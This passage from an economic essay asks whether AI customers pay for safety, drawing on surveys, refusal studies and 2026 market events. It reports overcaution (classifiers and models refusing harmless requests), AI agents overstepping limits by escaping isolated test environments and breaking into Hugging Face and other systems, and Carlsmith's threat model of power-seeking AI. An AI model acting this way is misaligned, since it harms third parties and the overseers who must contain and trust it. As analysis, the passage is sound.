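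Job losses harm workers, but a company may see them as a benefit. In McKinsey's later survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year. In the earlier survey, only 16% considered job losses a relevant risk. The two surveys asked different people, but the contrast makes sense if companies count the wages they save but not what workers lose.

That later survey ran from May 4 to June 8, 2026, with 1,719 participants in 97 countries. McKinsey again asked which AI risks their organisations were working to reduce, from a list that included inaccuracy, cybersecurity, national security and political stability. Tinkoff and colleagues compared 92 "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of their organisations' operating profit to AI and said it brought significant value, with 1,429 others. The high performers' organisations were working to reduce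 more of the risks. The difference was especially clear for attackers using AI to exploit technical weaknesses and for AI systems taking unauthorised or unintended actions.

Both of those risks can hurt the company itself. High performers were also more than three times as likely as others to be using agents at scale in most business functions, so they had more to lose if an agent misbehaved. They may instead just have been better managed, or companies that handle risk well may earn more from AI. There were only 92 high performers, too few to tell which explanation is right.

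### Harms that come back only in part

Some of the risks near the top of the list affect the buyer and other people at once. A company may leak its own plans, its clients' information, or both. ITPro reported that an engineer at Meta followed an AI agent's advice and ended up exposing sensitive user data to employees who had no right to see it. Those users had no say in whether Meta's engineers relied on an AI agent.

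Clients can penalize a company more easily than most third parties can, because they know whom they gave their data to and can take their business elsewhere. The GDPR also requires companies to report most leaks of personal data to a regulator, and to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Companies in the Sinch survey gave exposure of customers' data as their main reason for withdrawing an agent, probably in large part because the companies would have suffered from a leak too. A company has less to fear if the data belongs to people who aren't clients, such as the families mentioned in a patient's medical notes.

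Much less of the harm from a biased hiring tool comes back to the buyer. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 100 qualified applicants for a job. The company hires someone almost as good and loses very little, while each rejected applicant loses a chance at the job. Many countries allow applicants to sue for discrimination, but a person who gets a standard rejection letter may not know that an AI system read her application, and she can't see how it treated the others. In the McKinsey survey, organisations were more than twice as likely to call regulatory compliance relevant as they were to call fairness relevant. A company may therefore reduce bias only to the extent that it expects regulators or courts to notice it.

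Better information could help, but it would have to reach applicants as well as the buyer. As an example of good practice, Stanford HAI describes an employer that tells candidates it uses AI, explains the main factors in the decision, has a person review every rejection and lets candidates ask for reconsideration. Candidates who knew this much would be more likely to challenge a wrong decision, so a larger share of the harm would come back to the employer. Few employers have a selfish reason to give candidates this information, because it would make them easier to sue.

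Flattery is different because it harms the user, who may still like the product better for it. Someone who asks an AI system about a bad business plan and hears that it is brilliant may lose her savings. Stanford HAI describes a benchmark called INTIMA, in which researchers sent 368 prompts, of the kind people send to an AI companion, to four models from 2025 or earlier. Responses that encouraged the relationship were more common than responses that kept some distance. The encouraging responses included agreeing with the user when the model shouldn't, but also behaviour such as acting human, so the result doesn't measure flattery alone.

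Users who trust a chatbot may also go along with it when it is harmful. Stanford HAI cites a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts that users of the companion app Replika had shared online. The researchers found harms ranging from verbal abuse to privacy violations. They called it "algorithmic compliance" when users accepted harmful behaviour because they had come to trust or rely on the chatbot.

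According to the formula, all the harm from flattery falls on the buyer, so buyers should avoid AI that flatters them. In practice, a flattered user may never connect her loss with the advice, or may think the advice was good and she was unlucky. A safety rating could help her more than it would help a rejected job applicant, because she would be reading about a risk to herself. But she might not act on it, since she would have to give up something she enjoys.

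An employee may prefer an AI assistant that praises his reports, while his company bears the cost of the errors the assistant doesn't point out. If managers choose software by asking employees which one they like, the company may end up buying the more flattering system.

The table lists these harms, who bears each one first, and how it can come back to the buyer. It leaves out misuse (someone deliberately using an AI system to cause harm) and catastrophic misalignment (a system causing a disaster by pursuing aims nobody intended), because most of the victims would have no dealings with the buyer.

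| Harm | Who bears it first | Route back to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that the company relies on | The company | Lost work and bad decisions |
| Wrong answer given to the company's customer | The customer | Refunds, small claims, lost custom; most victims may not complain |
| Leak of the company's own secrets | The company | Direct loss |
| Leak of clients' data | The clients | Fines, lawsuits, lost clients |
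| Agent deletes or corrupts the company's systems | The company, then its clients | Lost records and downtime; clients who leave |
| Output that infringes copyright | The owner of the copyright | Lawsuit, which the seller may cover |
| Breach of a regulation | The people the rule protects | Fine, if the regulator finds out |
| Biased hiring tool | Rejected applicants | Discrimination claims, if applicants discover the bias; a few missed hires |
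| Flattering but bad advice | The user | Direct loss, which the user may not connect with the advice |

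## Which AI harms do not come back to the buyer?

Suppose a fraudster uses an AI system to write a pensioner a letter that appears to come from her bank, and she loses her savings. The system's other customers lose nothing and never hear about her. She doesn't know which system wrote the letter, or even that an AI wrote it.

The table of harms that come back to the buyer has no row for her, for false information that slightly misleads many people, or for a catastrophe that would kill the buyer along with everyone else. A selfish buyer has little incentive to pay for a safer system in any of these cases, but for different reasons.

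### Safeguards against other customers

A safeguard that makes an AI system refuse to write a fraudulent letter does nothing for an honest customer, because she would never ask for one. She could be a fraudster's next victim, but buying a system with the safeguard won't protect her, because the fraudster chooses which system he uses.

Companies that let outsiders use their AI have more at stake, so they have a selfish reason to want some safeguards, mainly against misuse that would embarrass them. If a visitor gets a bank's chatbot to write abuse, for example, the screenshots will show the bank's name.

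For other buyers, a misuse safeguard is mostly a drawback. A filter strict enough to stop fraudsters will also block some harmless requests. An honest customer notices the filter only when it blocks one of hers, because she never sees the fraudulent letters it stopped.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how much people dislike refusals. The study used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a request, gets answers from two AI models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled answers and used it to sort the answers in 49,938 comparisons. The classifier distinguished between refusals on ethical grounds, refusals for lack of ability (such as having no access to live prices), and disclaimers, where the model raised a concern but attempted the task anyway.

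| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Visitors minded ethical refusals more than admissions that the model couldn't do the task. Many of the ethical refusals probably protected nobody. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate speech and violence, did not flag 70% of the refused requests, and some of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. But even when the tool flagged the request, the refusal won only 11% of the time, compared with 7% when it didn't.

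Voting on Chatbot Arena was free, and each voter judged the answer to their own request. Nobody asked voters whether they wanted the model to refuse other people's harmful requests, which is what a misuse safeguard does. The site's visitors may also differ from ordinary customers.

Leaving a conversation is a stronger sign of annoyance than a vote. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how often a refusal makes people leave. AI models answer with some randomness, so the same model may refuse one request and grant a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this to compare users who had asked for much the same thing. The data allowed precise estimates for 13 pairings of a model with a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

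The loss depended partly on who was asking. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal among general users and 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain many risky requests. Users who stayed weren't always content either. In one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Kireyev warns that both sources of conversations attract enthusiasts and testers, so the figures may not carry over to consumer products. Abandoning a conversation is also a much smaller step than cancelling a subscription.

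People may dislike refusals even when a refusal would serve them better than an answer. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers (hallucinations), though they may not have recognised all of these as made up. Explaining the refusal raised satisfaction, but not to the level for hallucinations.

Developers can make a safeguard less unpleasant for users without removing it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 participants judge different ways of handling a risky request. Giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

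### The price of a cautious filter

Anthropic has been unusually open about choosing to inconvenience its own customers. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, programs that check every request for danger, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, because classifiers miss some dangerous content and users can sometimes trick them. It made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic conceded in its launch post that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

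Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported user complaints and Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic can pass most blocked requests to a less capable model, so the customer gets a reply, but not from the model she chose.

Suppose an honest customer opens 60 sessions a month and the safeguards wrongly interrupt 5% of them, slightly more than Anthropic's figure allows. If each of the three interruptions wastes ten minutes and her time is worth $30 an hour, she loses time worth $15 a month. She would pay up to $15 more a month for the same model without safeguards. A million customers like her would lose $180 million a year. Even if the safeguards prevented more harm than that, making society better off overall, each customer would still be better off without them.

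Safeguards hinder some customers far more than the average customer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that wrongly blocked 1.5% of questions from a basic chemistry test and 26% of those from an expert-level one. Such filters may therefore hinder a professional chemist a good deal, while a novelist never notices them. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer questions by mistake.

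A customer who runs into too many refusals can often find a model that refuses less, and someone planning a poisoning can switch just as easily as a biologist. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused between 0.6% (three models, including DeepSeek V3.2) and 94.9% (Kimi K2.6) of the same biology prompts.

A high refusal rate doesn't always provide more protection. *BioFirewall* reports how three Claude models handled biological sequences, both toxins and harmless ones.

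| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

In *BioFirewall* (2026), the difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 on toxins could be due to chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is much too large for that. Opus 4.8 therefore protected strangers about as well as Sonnet 5 while hindering honest biologists far less. Developers have a selfish reason to make such improvements, since their customers benefit. But customers would also welcome a filter that simply let more through, and they can't easily tell it from a more accurate one.

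A developer can lose some business when its filters block the wrong requests. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) left Claude Opus 5.5 out of its analysis because the model refused so many requests to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. In one task it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first, which suggests the wording set off the filter. Two earlier models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, did not refuse any requests.

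Safeguards also add computing costs. One academic guardrail in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) calls the model up to four times per request and typically raised the cost to between 1.1 and 2.3 times the unprotected cost. On a cheap Google model, a protected request still cost less than a tenth of a cent. That is negligible for an individual but could matter to a company that sends millions of requests.

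The cost of safeguards is likely to fall. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared four filter systems, and the one built for everyday use was the hardest to break and the cheapest to run. A safeguard that costs customers almost nothing doesn't depend on their willingness to pay.

### Models without safeguards

Some users go further and choose a model that won't refuse. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, to estimate how refusals affect which models people prefer. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. Requiring the same moderation for every model could therefore strengthen the large proprietary developers.

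Many AI models with their safeguards removed are also available. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 Hugging Face entries related to removing safeguards, including 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies. It also found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended such models.

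These numbers don't show how many people prefer a model without safeguards, or why. One person or automated program can download a model many times, and a few popular models may account for most of the total. Some downloaders may resemble the amateur who hacked 14 companies, while others may be novelists or chemists tired of refusals. Both groups see the safeguard as a defect, so a rating that gave a model credit for having one would help them avoid that model.

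### Harms that nobody can trace

Unlike the pensioner, many people harmed by false content don't know that they have lost anything. Suppose people use several AI systems to fill a city's review sites with invented praise, and a million residents each waste $2 on a bad meal, for a total loss of $2 million. A diner doesn't know that the review was invented, can't tell which system wrote it, and wouldn't spend an hour finding out to recover $2. If she subscribed to a system that refused to write fake reviews, she would be misled just as often, because other people's systems would still write them.

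Insecure software can harm third parties in the same way. If a company's AI-written program has a security flaw, attackers may break into the company's systems. They can also use its computers to attack strangers, as they did with hijacked cameras in the Mirai attacks. The company and the strangers may never learn where the flaw came from.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) distinguishes harm to people who don't use a product, which is an externality, from the dangers the product poses to its own customers. If customers can't find out about those dangers, companies invest too little in safety, and safety rules and product liability law are meant to correct this.

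A victim who knows that AI harmed her may still be unable to say which design choice was at fault, or whether to blame the developer, the company that built the application, the company that deployed it or the user. Bengio and colleagues count untraceable AI harms among the market's failures. They add that competition makes the problem worse, since a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Leading developers have voluntarily adopted some of the same safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

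A model can also endanger people because it is popular. A few models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one of them could cause failures in all these sectors at once. A hospital that picks the same model as every other hospital may be making the best choice for its own patients, but it also slightly raises the risk that all the hospitals fail at the same time, and nobody charges it for that added risk.

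Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, observe that those who cause AI's social harms generally don't suffer them. One of their examples is higher electricity bills. A utility in Ohio told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. They also list misinformation, insecure systems and catastrophic risk. Electricity is the easiest of these to deal with because the harm appears as a sum on a bill. The harm from misinformation isn't measured this way, which may be one reason so few organisations in McKinsey's survey were working on political stability.

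The theory is better established than the facts about AI. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares many potential AI harms to pollution and tobacco, but notes that there are no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It also raises the objection that a developer that releases a risky model could lose its reputation and its users' trust. In the long run, that might push developers towards safety more strongly than short-term competition suggests.

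Reputation can restrain a developer only if people connect the harm with its product. They can do this after a scandal with a known victim, but they are unlikely to when the harm consists of a million bad meals. Even when people can trace an accident to the product, they may blame someone other than the developer. Tsoy assumes that the companies using a language model bear the cost of accidents, because it is difficult to hold the model's provider responsible for how other companies train and use it.

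### A catastrophe that includes the buyer

Catastrophic misalignment is different because an AI system that escaped human control and killed everyone would kill the buyer too. But her own purchase barely changes the odds of this happening, so she has less selfish reason to buy from a careful developer than the stakes suggest.

An invented example shows by how little. Suppose a billion people use a careless developer's AI, and if they all switched to a careful developer, the chance of a disaster that kills everyone would fall by 1 percentage point. If every switch contributes equally, hers lowers the chance by 1 in 100 billion. Suppose also that preventing one death is worth $10 million. Her switch is then worth to her

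$10,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = $0.0001,

or a hundredth of a cent. To the world's 8 billion people together, it is worth

8,000,000,000 × $0.0001 = $800,000.

A selfish customer wouldn't pay one cent more for the careful developer's product, although her switch would be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to the world. If all billion customers switched, each one's risk from the disaster would fall by 1 percentage point, which at the same rate is worth $100,000 to each of them. But no customer can get that benefit by switching alone, and she gets almost all of it without switching if the others switch. Protection from the disaster is therefore a public good, like the lighthouse in Pigou's example.

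Every input here except the world's population is an assumption, and some are much shakier than others. The dollar value placed on a life matters least. At the $5.8 million that the US Department of Transportation once used, the switch would be worth $464,000 to the world and still far less than a cent to her. The assumed fall of 1 percentage point and its equal division among customers are close to guesses, since nobody has measured how a developer's sales affect the chance of disaster. Her effect would be smaller if the developer would carry on regardless, or if other customers took her place. It could even be harmful if her money helped the careful developer build dangerous systems sooner. The calculation also leaves out people not yet born, who would increase the benefit to the world but not to her.

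To justify paying $20 on selfish grounds, she would have to believe that her switch lowered the chance of disaster by 1 in 500,000, which is 200,000 times the assumed effect. That is hard to believe of one customer among a billion, because 5,000 people like her would then remove a whole percentage point of risk.

A large company could have more effect. If it provided 1% of the careless developer's revenue and its switch had 1% of the total effect, it would lower the chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000. The world would gain $8 trillion, while the manager who decided to switch would gain $1,000 in personal safety. The manager's gain is not negligible, but it is small compared with the cost of changing a large company's software.

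Concern for others changes the result far more. If the customer counted strangers' losses at 5 cents on the dollar, like the manager choosing between systems A and B, she would pay up to $40,000 to switch, according to the formula for the highest premium. Nobody pays that for a chatbot subscription. A weight of about a thousandth of a cent on the dollar would justify paying $10.

Customers who wouldn't pay even $10 may think that switching has no effect, which is reasonable when the odds are this small. Or their concern may not grow with the size of the harm, as in the survey about saving birds from oil ponds. In that case, someone might pay a few dollars for a good catastrophic-risk rating because of the warm glow of supporting a careful developer, and the amount would have little to do with the number of lives at stake.

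### Would fear of ruin restrain the developer?

A developer might be careful even if no customer paid for safety, because a disaster would drive customers away. Joseph Carlsmith considers this objection in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He grants that safety failures can bring public anger, regulation and heavy costs, and that the incentives to prevent large-scale, harmful power-seeking by AI seem especially clear. He also expects caution to become more likely as the stakes rise.

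The risk of losing their company could lead a developer's owners to spend a great deal on safety. Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion and could cut the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by 1 percentage point. The owners would lose the whole $1 trillion in the disaster, so the cut is worth up to $10 billion to them.

A firm can't lose more than it is worth. At $10 million a life, the death of everyone on Earth is a loss of $80 quadrillion, 80,000 times the value of a $1 trillion firm. Cutting the risk of that loss by one percentage point is worth $800 trillion to the world but only $10 billion to the firm. If the cut required a delay that cost the firm $20 billion in profit, owners who cared only about money would refuse.

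The limit applies to smaller disasters too. If this firm had to pay $10 million for each death it caused, 100,000 deaths would bankrupt it, and any deaths beyond that would cost its owners nothing. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof.

The people who run the firm would die too, and some of them surely think about it. But at the assumed rate, a 1-point cut in risk is worth only $100,000 to a director for her own safety. If she owns $500 million of the firm's shares, a delay that lowered their price by 1% would cost her $5 million. A very rich person may put a much higher price on her life, so she is probably more cautious than the $100,000 suggests.

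Customers also can't punish a developer for failures they don't know about. Carlsmith worries less about AI systems that misbehave too often to be useful than about capable systems that behave well enough to attract users but are still disposed to seek power in ways nobody intended. He expects these to be substantially easier to build than fully safe systems. If he is right, the threat of losing customers would push developers to remove the misbehaviour that customers can see, but the systems could still be dangerous.

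## Have AI customers left a developer over harm to others?

Customers can punish a developer only for harm they hear about, and in 2026 they heard about several cases. In January, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to create sexualised images of real people. At the end of February, Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed one instead. In July, news began to come out that AI agents being tested had broken into other organisations' computers.

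Each case has a date, so we can compare a developer's customer numbers before and after it. Economists call this a natural experiment because events, rather than researchers, change the conditions. But other things changed in the same weeks, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The user numbers are also estimates, mostly from firms such as Sensor Tower, Apptopia and Similarweb, which track samples of phones and computers and whose figures sometimes differ.

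### The weekend of the Pentagon deal

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted the military to be free to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he threatened to end the contract and label the company a national security risk if it did not agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million.

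Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published Sensor Tower's estimates of app activity after the deal. On the Saturday, US uninstalls of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, rose 295% from the day before. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store rose 775%. Claude became the top free iPhone app in the US that day, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

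Most people kept using ChatGPT, which makes the 295% figure less dramatic. Its daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but the total was still only 2% lower than the week before. Part of the Saturday drop was probably due to the weekend. Visits to ChatGPT's website were 17% lower on the Sunday, although Lee seems to have compared that Sunday with a Monday. At the time, ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's.

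The firms disagree on whether new customers stayed away. Sensor Tower estimated that US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 5% on Sunday, March 1. Digiday reported Similarweb figures in which they rose by almost 4% to 312,210, while Claude's rose by 69% to 185,510. Both firms found that Claude gained a lot of users in a few days, but it is much less clear how many of them had left ChatGPT.

### What was left by the summer

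Apptopia publishes a monthly estimate of how American users of the main chatbot apps are split among them. The table combines figures from Blacker's *ChatGPT Market Share Falls to 45% While Google Gemini Climbs to 25%* (2026) with figures from two of the firm's later briefs, the March and April editions of *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

| Share of daily users in the US | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
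| ChatGPT | 45% | 42% | 39% |
| Google's Gemini | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Grok | 15% | 15% | 14% |
| Claude | 1.5% | 4% | 10% |

ChatGPT lost about 3 percentage points of share in March, the first full month after the deal. It had lost about as much in February, nearly all of it before the deal, and an average of 2.5 points a month since August. If its share would otherwise have kept falling at that average rate, the boycott reduced it by less than one point in March. Claude gained 6 points that month, so at least some of its new users must have come from other apps or been new to chatbots.

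Use of Claude kept growing. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that monthly visits to its website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then levelled off at around 950 million. The share of new users still using it after six months rose from 25% to 45%. Surveys of American adults by the research organisation Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos show a smaller change. The share who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. Only 50 to 90 people in each survey used Claude, so the rise could be partly chance, and Epoch AI warns that the surveys can't show its cause.

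ChatGPT also grew. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported in June that the app had 62% more monthly users than a year earlier. Its worldwide market share slipped from 50% in January to 46% at the end of May, according to Sunil's *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time* (2026). In its June brief, Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's daily users in the United States had fallen by 12% since the start of the year. But Microsoft's Copilot, which the boycott did not target, had lost 60% of its daily users over the same months.

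People kept deleting ChatGPT more often than a year earlier, but the protest faded considerably within two months. *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites* reports Sensor Tower data showing that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. Some of the increase would have happened anyway because ChatGPT had more users. If its audience was about 62% larger in both months, each user was roughly three times as likely to uninstall it in March as a year earlier, and 1.4 times as likely in April.

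Many of the people who took up Claude never left ChatGPT. In January, 58% of Claude's American app users also used ChatGPT, and by May 66% did. A boycott should have pushed that figure down. In Apptopia's July brief, most people who tried a second chatbot then spent more time in their old one. The only exception was ChatGPT users who installed Claude, who spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. Claude therefore took some use away from ChatGPT, but a better product would have done that even without the Pentagon deal.

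### Why did people switch?

Claude was already rising in the App Store before the dispute became front-page news, from 124th at the end of January to about 42nd in early February. Anthropic then ran Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, and Claude climbed into the top 10. Anthropic's ads promoted a chatbot without interruptions, which benefits the user rather than third parties. The dispute then took Claude to first place.

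Anthropic also made switching easier in the same few days. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude is suddenly the most popular iPhone app following Pentagon feud*, notes that on the Friday of the dispute the company released a simpler way to import a user's history from other chatbots. The following Monday it gave free users a memory feature previously reserved for paying users. Apptopia credits Claude's success mainly to better products and campaigns to get people to install the app.

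Similarweb found that only 0.46% of visits to Claude's website came from paid traffic, but that doesn't rule out the advertising explanation. The figure leaves out people who see a television ad and type in Claude's address, and people who install the app after seeing an ad for it.

Card payments are better evidence than downloads because they show customers spending money. The analysis firm Indagari examined the transactions of about 28 million American consumers and found that Claude was gaining paid subscribers in record numbers, with a surge between January and February. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* attributes the growth partly to the Pentagon dispute and partly to new products. The timing points more to the ads and new products, because the dispute came to a head only on the last two days of February. But the dispute was already in the news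 before then, and subscriptions were still setting records in early March.

Some of those who left had political reasons. The boycott, called QuitGPT, began weeks before the Pentagon deal. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reports that its organisers claimed 700,000 pledges in February, a number nobody had independently checked. On its website, QuitGPT said it aimed to make chief executives "think twice before they get in bed with Trump" and noted that ChatGPT's users tend to be young and progressive. Supporters objected to US immigration authorities' use of AI, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump.

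Customers who leave for political reasons may also care about third parties. Someone who leaves ChatGPT because of how immigration officers might use AI, for example, may be thinking of the immigrants. But a better safety rating wouldn't keep a customer who leaves because a developer's president gave money to Trump, and a customer who admires Trump might stay however dangerous the developer's models were.

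The harm also did not fall entirely on strangers, since an American who worries about mass domestic surveillance may be worried about being watched herself. Download figures don't show how many users were thinking of their own privacy and how many were thinking of people whom autonomous weapons could harm.

Leaving was also very easy. A free user gave up a few minutes and perhaps some saved conversations, though she could now take those with her. Under the formula for the highest premium, she switches if her concern for others is worth more to her than those few minutes, which can be true even if she counts a stranger's dollar as a cent or less. The historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter of QuitGPT, saw this ease as a strength. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto quotes his view that boycotts succeed when they have a clear target and people have good alternatives.

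Alberto also estimated how little the boycott could cost OpenAI. QuitGPT later claimed 2.5 million supporters, including people who had only shared it on social media. Even if all of them had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. Alberto calculated that if 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026.

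OpenAI still responded within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. He promised further safeguards against surveillance of Americans, although these left obvious loopholes, according to TechSpot. The tuna canners had also responded to anger that barely reduced their sales. Customers may not deserve all the credit, because Altman also had to face his own employees, and planned a meeting with them that week.

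The boycott is evidence that some customers will leave a developer over harm to others. That is consistent with the claim about safety ratings, which allows that buyers care a little about strangers. A little concern is enough to explain why people left one free product for another. Customers who gave up a product they preferred, or who paid more for Claude than they had paid for ChatGPT, would be evidence against the claim, but the figures don't show how many there were.

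### A buyer that rejected the limits

The Pentagon was also a customer, and it left Anthropic over limits meant to protect other people. As far as the dispute shows, it would have paid more for Claude without them, which makes it a legal and respectable buyer for whom a safeguard has negative value. The possible victims of mass surveillance took no part in the negotiation, just as the neighbours in Pigou's factory example took no part in the factory's contracts.

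Amodei argued that some of the harm would have fallen on the Pentagon itself, because today's AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. The Pentagon either disagreed or thought that the decision was its own to make. The second explanation is plausible, because Altman said that OpenAI's contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, much as Anthropic had demanded. If that is accurate, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a seller insisting on them. Customers who moved from ChatGPT to Claude would then have been choosing between two developers with similar rules on paper. Anthropic also didn't oppose all military work, and had been supplying models to the government's classified networks since June 2024.

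Other business customers followed the Pentagon. Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label normally used for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and the journalist Barbara Booth reported that defence contractors were dropping its technology. They were protecting their own business and had no reason to think that Claude had become more dangerous to anyone. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so some contractors may have gone further than they had to. A federal judge later blocked the ban.

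The sums help explain why a developer might listen to such a customer. The Pentagon deal was worth up to $200 million, possibly spread over several years. In Alberto's scenario of 10 million departing users, OpenAI would have lost $120 million a year. These amounts are of the same order of magnitude, so one buyer who dislikes a safeguard can offset millions of users who like it.

Anthropic kept growing after it lost the Pentagon as a customer. Booth's sources put its annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at nearly $20 billion in early March, up from about $14 billion a few weeks before. Those sources were unnamed, but the company's later accounts show that revenue kept rising steeply.

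### Grok kept its users

The people in Grok's sexualised images were third parties. Many of them may never have used the chatbot, and the users who made the images got what they wanted. If customers punish developers for harm to others, some of Grok's customers should have left in January.

Instead, Grok's share of daily chatbot-app users in the US rose from 12% in December to a record 15.2% in January and stayed there in February. The share had been rising since September, when it was 8%, but January's 3-point gain was faster than the autumn's monthly average. People may have come for the images, because the scandal put Grok in the news, or because xAI had improved it, and the figures don't separate these reasons. The figures cover Grok's own app, so they probably miss people who used it inside X, Musk's social network.

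Grok did lose users later. Its share fell to 13.5% in March, and Apptopia reported in July that its daily users in the US had dropped by 28% since April. The scandal is an unlikely cause, because users disgusted in January had no reason to wait until spring. By then Claude was attracting some Grok users, and several other chatbot apps were shrinking too. Apptopia thought that mostly casual users were leaving Grok.

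xAI restricted the image feature, and a loss of customers can hardly have been the reason when use of the app was at a record. Regulators and app stores had more power over the company. A government can fine a service or block it, and Apple or Google can remove an app from its store, whether or not a single user minds what the app does. Usage figures can't show which of them mattered more to xAI, or how much its own judgement counted.

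The comparison with ChatGPT a month later counts against the idea that customers respond to the size of a harm. Grok's images had identifiable victims, while nobody had yet been hurt under OpenAI's new contract. But ChatGPT's users had a campaign asking them to leave and an obvious alternative. The two products may also have had different kinds of users. Grok attracts users from X, and people who objected to Musk may have avoided it from the start, which would have left it few customers to lose over an ethical scandal.

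### When agents broke into other companies' systems

In July, in the best-known of the summer's incidents, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Alspach (2026) writes in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* that similar incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos and models from Meta and Google. Hof (2026) reports in *More agents go rogue* that in September a researcher linked a group of agents, at least two of them from OpenAI, to break-ins at a government agency and elsewhere. In some of the tests, the developers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, so ordinary customers were using models with stronger safeguards.

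Hugging Face had not ordered the test and gained nothing from it. The developers' customers lost nothing when Hugging Face's systems were breached. A company that cancelled its contract with OpenAI over the breach would have been acting on behalf of a third party, or taking the breach as a warning about its own risks.

Companies seldom announce that they have cancelled a software contract, and a government office can stop using a tool without telling anyone, so revenue is better evidence of whether customers have left. Anthropic published its accounts in October, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion. In the third quarter, from July to September, revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the quarter before.

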